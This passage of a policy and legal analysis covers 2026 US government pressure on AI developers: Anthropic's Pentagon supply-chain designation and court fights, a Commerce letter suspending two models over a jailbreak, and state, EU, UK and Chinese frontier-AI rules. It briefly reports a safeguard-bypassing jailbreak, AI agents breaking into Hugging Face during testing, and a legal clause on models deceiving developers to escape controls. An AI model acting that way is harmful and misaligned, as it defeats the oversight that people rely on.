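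That autumn the department wanted Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

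On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats relied on contradictory claims about whether Anthropic was a danger to the country or essential to it.

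Amodei publicly answered on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

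The government never used the Defense Production Act, whose scarcity test fits a trained model poorly. The supply-chain label had no scarcity test but did have other conditions. One of the two laws Hegseth relied on required him to consult procurement or other relevant officials, find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. The department's regulations also required a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

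### Two designations and two courts

On March 4 Anthropic received notice of two designations under different laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security computer systems. The other, § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude suppliers from a range of purchases. A challenge to the second designation goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9.

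| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation for the time being |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, but sped up the case |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and found the blocked actions unlawful |
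| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the § 4713 designation, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. A company making this claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win if it proves that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

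Lin inferred the officials' motive from their own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He finished the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Two days later, and a day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

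In his memo, Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. After the company showed that it had no technical means of doing this, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new model before using it, and that nobody had identified a reason to expect sabotage.

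Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it acts as a sovereign. Judge Lin held that a ban extending to companies' private dealings with each other went well beyond a customer's decision, and that the government had denied Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it. Her ruling protects a developer that refuses a request from extra punishment, but the developer can still lose the contract because the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

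In April, the D.C. Circuit had said the case raised "novel and difficult questions". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They still declined to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

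In September the majority upheld the designation without disputing Lin's conclusions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that § 4713 requires no bad motive, because the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and that the department could reasonably fear a future version would decline something the department considered necessary. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports her view that the 2018 law requires the same hostile intent as the older one.

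The two courts apparently weighed the same two incidents and reached different conclusions. In 2025 Claude had declined some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly on a fix. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Secretary's fear was reasonable, and it found these incidents sufficient to show that it was.

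Lin's position on sabotage is more convincing, since the government abandoned its main technical claim. The D.C. Circuit's concern about refusals is more realistic, but its reading of the law has no obvious limit. Every frontier developer trains its models to decline some requests, so the Pentagon could exclude any of them under this reading. Anthropic raised a similar objection when it asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

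On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been on hold at both sides' request.

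For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department, but the rest of the government can buy it. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. The article also reports, citing CNBC, that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

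### A request Anthropic accepted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, less than two weeks after Lin's injunction. It limited the model to selected partners, who use it defensively to find and fix weaknesses in software. It briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company had access. On April 17 Amodei discussed collaborating on Mythos with senior White House officials, and around that time the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to deploy it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was defending in court its claim that the company was a threat.

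When the White House objected to wider access to Mythos that spring, Anthropic accepted. This request was much easier to grant than the Pentagon's. Anthropic had already restricted the model on its own judgement, and officials worried about the same hackers that it did. The company also had good reason to avoid a second quarrel with an administration that was already trying to blacklist it. Any of these reasons could explain the acceptance, so it is weak evidence of how much pressure the company felt. Because Anthropic agreed, no judge examined the officials' emails or asked them to justify the request, whereas Lin did both in the Pentagon dispute.

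### The letter of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models. The company described it as an order "to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

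Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, because an internet address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship. The company could comply only by closing both models to everyone, which it did within hours.

Both sides agree that someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting the model to ignore its safeguards. Press reports said it was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the concern to the White House.

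David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. On this account, the letter was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that turned up a few minor software flaws, which the government had known about before Fable's release and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company did not think this justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

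Neither account came from a neutral party, and outsiders could not test the jailbreak. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which helps Anthropic's case. But Amazon had money at stake in Anthropic's success, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Hegseth made the government's motives look worse by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

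The shutdown also affected allied governments that were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their critical systems. A week earlier, Trump had signed a memorandum insisting that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, concluded from the shutdown that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

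Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a leading model could damage confidence in the whole American industry. Access returned that summer after the government gave what Axios called a nod, so the officials who had cut off access also controlled when it resumed.

### Is remote use an export?

The letter's legal basis was not public. Rozenshtein thought Commerce had most likely used an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods, and they count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. That would explain why the letter mentioned employees. How far such an order can reach depends on what the department claims to be controlling.

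A control on the model's weights would fit the law well, because the weights are technology. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights. They only send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. A control on weights would therefore not affect ordinary foreign users, but it would bar some of Anthropic's own researchers, possibly including people the company needed to repair the flaw.

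The department could instead claim to control certain answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a controlled hacking tool could arguably qualify. That would support a ban on dangerous answers, but to ban a foreign teacher from asking for a lesson plan, officials would have to argue that the safeguards are so weak that any access might produce a dangerous answer. The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was therefore also matters legally.

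The broadest claim is that any use of the model is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreign remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already applied. A court could still defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did, but on the ordinary reading of the regulations, an order against all foreign use went further than the law clearly allows.

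The regulations can also be hard to challenge. The 2018 law behind them exempts most export-control decisions from the statute companies normally use to contest an agency's action. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the law or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that the agency acted unreasonably.

### OpenAI says yes

About two weeks after the letter, OpenAI accepted the government's request to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Nobody is known to have threatened OpenAI. The June executive order had just invited developers to give the government an early look, so the request also fit an officially voluntary procedure.

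Even without a threat, OpenAI could see what an export letter could do. The government had shut down a competitor's best models on a Friday evening over a flaw that the competitor said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shared.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American courts have a doctrine on informal government pressure, but they developed it to protect speech rather than products. It began with *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from harmful reading. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped filling orders for the listed books and returned its stock. The Supreme Court held that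 this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court had to assume this was true at that early stage, and it ruled unanimously that the association had stated a valid First Amendment claim. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power over a third party to punish or suppress the group's speech.

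The justices discussed four considerations that lower courts had used to separate persuasion from coercion:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the listener
- whether the listener perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences

No single factor is decisive in judging whether a government request is coercive, but a request is harder to ignore when the official has more direct power over the listener. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in NRA v. Vullo did not guarantee the NRA a remedy, and in 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

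A month after *Vullo*, the Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social-media users had sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an order against the officials. They could not show that the government had caused the removals or would cause more, because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before some of the contacts. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

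### Does the doctrine cover a model release?

First Amendment protection covers what a developer says. Judge Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. She protected Anthropic's public criticism, so her ruling did not depend on whether Claude's answers, or the decision to sell Claude, are speech. Under this reasoning, a developer that refused the same demand in private and never mentioned it would have a weaker claim. Companies that expect a dispute therefore have a legal reason to make it public, although Michael's memo shows that publicity can also provoke the penalty.

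Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is itself speech. The 1999 ruling on encryption code suggested that it might be, but the court's decision to rehear that case left the question open. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a suit against a chatbot company, declined at an early stage to treat a model's output as speech. A request to change what a model says about politics would be close to the situation in *Bantam Books*. If the government instead asked a developer to hold back a model because it can break into computers, a court could easily treat the request as ordinary safety regulation, since it concerns what the product does.

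Under the four considerations, Hegseth's ultimatum was plainly a threat, because it set a deadline, named a penalty and came from an official who could impose it. Much of it was still lawful, since a customer may threaten to stop buying. In Lin's view, the illegality came from penalties that went beyond purchasing and from the motive behind them. The considerations conflict for the GPT-5.6 request. Its tone was apparently cordial and nobody is known to have mentioned consequences, but the government had enormous power over the developer and had very recently demonstrated that power.

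Even if that request was unlawful, probably nobody would sue over it. OpenAI praised the process, and a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would struggle to show that the government caused the delay, because a developer has its own safety reasons to start with a small group. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost on the same problem. The Anthropic customer who sued over the June 12 letter can trace the shutdown to the government much more easily. Courts can therefore review orders, but they will seldom see requests that succeeded, which are the ones officials need the least justification to make.

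### Did punishing one refusal bind everyone else?

Lin thought the government meant its actions in February as a public example to deter others, presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. Contractors told her they feared similar treatment without any findings or process. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked about the consequences of dealing with the company.

A single penalty could change how other companies answer government requests. In the invented figures used earlier, a promise costs a developer $25 million and a blocked product costs $300 million. If a delay also costs $25 million, a developer should agree to it whenever it thinks refusing carries more than about an 8 percent chance of an order blocking the product. Most developers would probably have put that chance near zero before June 2026, but few could have put it below 8 percent after June 12.

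OpenAI's agreement two weeks later fits this account, but OpenAI might have agreed without any threat. It had let the government test its models since 2024 and had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful new one. The Pentagon case is even weaker evidence. Hegseth told Anthropic before the deadline that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, so he did not need to frighten them into agreement.

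The strongest evidence against the claim is Anthropic's own conduct. No developer had more reason to fear the administration, yet if Sacks is right, the company refused again in June, three months after the designation. Its punishment also did not ruin it. Anthropic had estimated that the Pentagon's actions, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but Lin's injunction blocked the broadest of them, and in November the company went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A competitor might conclude that refusing is expensive but survivable, at least for a large company with good lawyers.

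Competitors may also have drawn a different lesson, that being on bad terms with the administration was more dangerous than having a jailbreak or saying no, because the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models. That would encourage companies to seek officials' favour in general, which makes officials' requests more effective without making any particular one binding. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). If that ruling survives, refusing the Pentagon will become riskier for every supplier, because officials will no longer need to show that the supplier had a hostile motive.

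### Did the facts justify the order?

The government's own record contradicts the explanation that the Pentagon's actions as a whole were a response to real dangers and that Anthropic happened to be the company involved. A worry about sabotage can't explain a ban at agencies with no security role, or the "very close" email. The explanation is plausible for the narrower decision to exclude Claude from defence work, because a military that relies on a model has good reason to worry about refusals, and a court has accepted that this justifies the exclusion.

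The record for June 12 is much thinner. A serious jailbreak in a widely used model with strong hacking skills would be a good reason to act within hours, and the government had no statute designed for this. But a ban on foreigners is poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The ban makes more sense as a way to get the model withdrawn, which officials had already requested. They appear to have stretched the only quick legal tool they had.

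Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay on AI policy that the government should have the legal power to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Under such a law, an independent tester would have examined the jailbreak and compared it with what GPT-5.5 could do, whereas the public now has only Sacks's description and Anthropic's denial.

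## Where have voluntary AI safety practices become law?

California, New York and Illinois turned AI developers' voluntary safety practices into legal duties between September 2025 and July 2026. The European Union passed a law first and then invited companies to sign a voluntary code on how to follow it. Britain still relies on agreements with developers. China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and its officials also give informal instructions.

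### California's two attempts

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that went well beyond what companies were already doing. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to undergo a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He thought it too broad and poorly matched to actual risks, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association.

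Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Bommasani and colleagues delivered their report in June 2025. In July, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report's advice to "trust, but verify" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Analysts at the California Legislature described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

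SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's cancelled order. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The table compares the earlier practices with the clauses that replaced them.

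| Voluntary practice | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, which Anthropic and others had published since 2023 | A large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, follow it and review it every year |
| Reports published alongside new models, often called system cards | Every covered developer must publish a report by the day of release, and a large one must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside testers |
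| Sharing safety information with governments | Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury |
| Internal channels for staff concerns at some companies | No covered developer may retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and a large one must run an anonymous channel |
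| Public promises without penalties | The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it |

Large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company. This requirement covers models before they are released to the public, and the 2023 White House commitments had no equivalent.

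### What the company still controls

SB 53 still leaves the most important decisions to the developer, which chooses the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and the safeguards that apply. The developer can change both if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented the change. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but it can avoid the fine by rewriting the framework first and publishing its reasons.

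This gives companies a reason to promise less. The law partly offsets this by requiring a framework to cover ten topics, including theft of model weights and models that get around human oversight. A company that wrote something vague on each topic might still comply.

Companies can no longer quietly ignore their own written policies. Wang and colleagues could check whether companies kept the 2023 commitments only by looking at what the companies chose to publish. California's Attorney General, by contrast, can sue a company, and a judge can then order it to produce documents. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that this kind of mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

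The incident clause is weaker than it looks. A "critical safety incident" generally requires a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The only exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, so the company probably had to report it only if that exception applied. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law, accept that California still needs to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. (Some of the contributors now work for California's emergency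 office, Anthropic or OpenAI, so they know the subject well but aren't all disinterested.)

The whistle-blower clause has a similar gap, because it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. California's general whistle-blower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but an engineer outside the safety team has much less protection when reporting a serious danger that breaks no rule.

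### Why developers came round

Anthropic's position shifted less than OpenAI's. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 in 2024 and, after getting some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. According to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*, the company said it would prefer a federal law but that the technology would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. It also asked for more detail on safety tests in future. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but by December 2025 it was voicing support for New York's similar act, while still asking for a federal law.

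The simplest explanation is that the bills changed more than the companies did. The 2025 bills dropped SB 1047's liability for developers, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, and SB 53 can't be used to stop a release. Much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, which puts companies on an equal footing instead of creating new duties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. That made the law easy to comply with for developers that already published frameworks. The fines add little cost, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

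Lobbying explains part of the change in the bills. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the industry. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got a small part of this, as SB 53 lets the emergency office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict.

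That clause could make voluntary federal guidance binding. If California accepted a federal guidance document and a developer chose to report under it, failing to follow the guidance would violate California law, even though the federal government that wrote the guidance could not enforce it.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred some releases and set fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, as Davis Polk explains. The final text, which she signed in March 2026, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Its requirements for frameworks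 and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York kept two provisions that California lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must also register with the department and pay a share of its costs. The older cases suggest that the new office may matter more than the reporting deadline, because from January 1, 2027 New York will already have the power to write rules if a failure occurs, as the American pipeline agency did.

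Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that neither of the other two states requires this, and that fines again reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also bars its cities from adding their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

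Annual audits depend on competent auditors, and the AI auditing profession barely exists. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that address this shortage. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework", under which a state agency sets requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of "independent verification organizations". SB 813 does not require developers to hire these organisations. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. Legislative staff at the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the verification organisations "effectively super-auditors" who could judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum, and noted that technology trade associations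 opposed SB 813.

Illinois law will therefore create demand for auditors a year after California begins setting standards for them. This timing works less well for the White House Accord, whose signatories are due to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, the day before California's SB 813 takes effect.

All three states could enforce these laws against the same few companies, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". A federal law could override that framework, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

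### The European Union wrote the law first

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT became popular. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, but the final law made the duties binding. Every provider of general-purpose models must now document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026.

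The Act describes these duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice with input from nearly a thousand participants. The code, published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance another way.

About two dozen companies signed at the start, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the first list. (The list of over 180 signatories that the Commission published in August 2026 belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting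 AI models under the microscope* (2026) makes clear.)

Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI harms a company's public image less than refusing a White House pledge, but it also does less to free the company from obligations. Meta refused to sign and kept all its duties under the AI Act. Companies can still choose their method, as they could in the voluntary stage, but they can no longer do nothing. Much of the content of the voluntary practices also remains, since the code's safety chapter requires a written framework with risk thresholds much like those the companies had been publishing.

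The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections, restrict a model's access to the market, and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of $20 billion could owe $600 million, while California could seek $1 million per violation.

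### From a cooperative tone to formal requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Three weeks after its powers began, the office sent its first formal requests. Some asked the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the office's informal compliance talks.

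The letters' title, "Simple request for information", makes their legal force easy to misjudge. For some AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, the Act provides for fines if a provider fails to answer.

In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, revealed that the EU AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office had first reviewed the companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient. This is the closest thing in AI so far to the gradual escalation in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

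The companies had replied by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests. The case is legally uncertain because the Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, the Act will not cover such incidents, just as an American review before release would not.

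### Britain's missing bill

Britain has the most experienced government AI testers, but their work has no basis in law. Labour's 2024 manifesto included a promise of binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the plan that July in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation. In 2025 ministers delayed the bill, reportedly at first to stay in step with the Trump administration and then in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By autumn 2026 they had introduced neither bill.

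The AI Security Institute still depends on developers' consent. In 2024, months after companies had promised early access to their models, several had reportedly not given it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul summit commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full details of its safety tests. Even if the accusation was correct, no official could penalise the company.

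The British government has a large majority in Parliament and could pass the bill. But the bill would add little while developers keep cooperating with the institute, and ministers who want American investment have reason not to pass it. Developers may keep cooperating partly because a bill remains possible, but each postponement makes that threat less believable.

### China's filing system

China regulated generative AI instead of relying mainly on company promises. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials call this a filing, but it works much like a licence because companies have generally had to wait for acceptance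 before opening a chatbot to the public. About 300 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

Companies influenced the text. The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. After public comments, the regulator instead asked for effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research that isn't offered to the public.

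The detailed test is a technical document that a national standards committee issued in 2024, which the regulator uses although it isn't a law. A company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination and personal rights, so outsiders learn little from a pass about whether a model could help build a weapon. Frontier safety in China has stayed closer to the Western voluntary model. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance.

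Informal instructions haven't disappeared either. In 2025 officials reportedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, without publishing any rule. A company that must return to the same regulator for its next filing has good reason to follow such advice. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same problem in Washington.

### Who pushed the laws through

None of the three state laws followed an AI disaster. California and New York acted in 2025, and Pritzker signed the Illinois act shortly before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. This counts against the tentative finding from the older cases that a visible failure and few veto points together best predict a binding rule.

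Company demand doesn't explain the laws well either. SB 53's sponsors were three advocacy organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. Developers mostly influenced what the bills contained. Their best opportunity came when a bill reached the governor, since Newsom vetoed the strict bill and Hochul made her signature depend on softer terms. Legislators started the process, and Pritzker gave the usual reason when he told reporters that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

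Failures may have been necessary for regulating older industries because the rules that followed were expensive. A law that mostly repeats what the largest companies already do needs less political support, so legislators can pass it without a recent accident. SB 1047 would have required more, had no accident behind it, and failed. Accidents did happen in the summer of 2026, but the AI safety audits that California had just added to its statutes by the last week of September were optional. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes AI executives in Washington endorsing self-regulation that same week.

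## Will Congress replace the voluntary arrangement with a statute?

California, New York and Illinois passed their laws without an AI accident to prompt them. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, despite several accidents that summer.

### The July breach and the federal response

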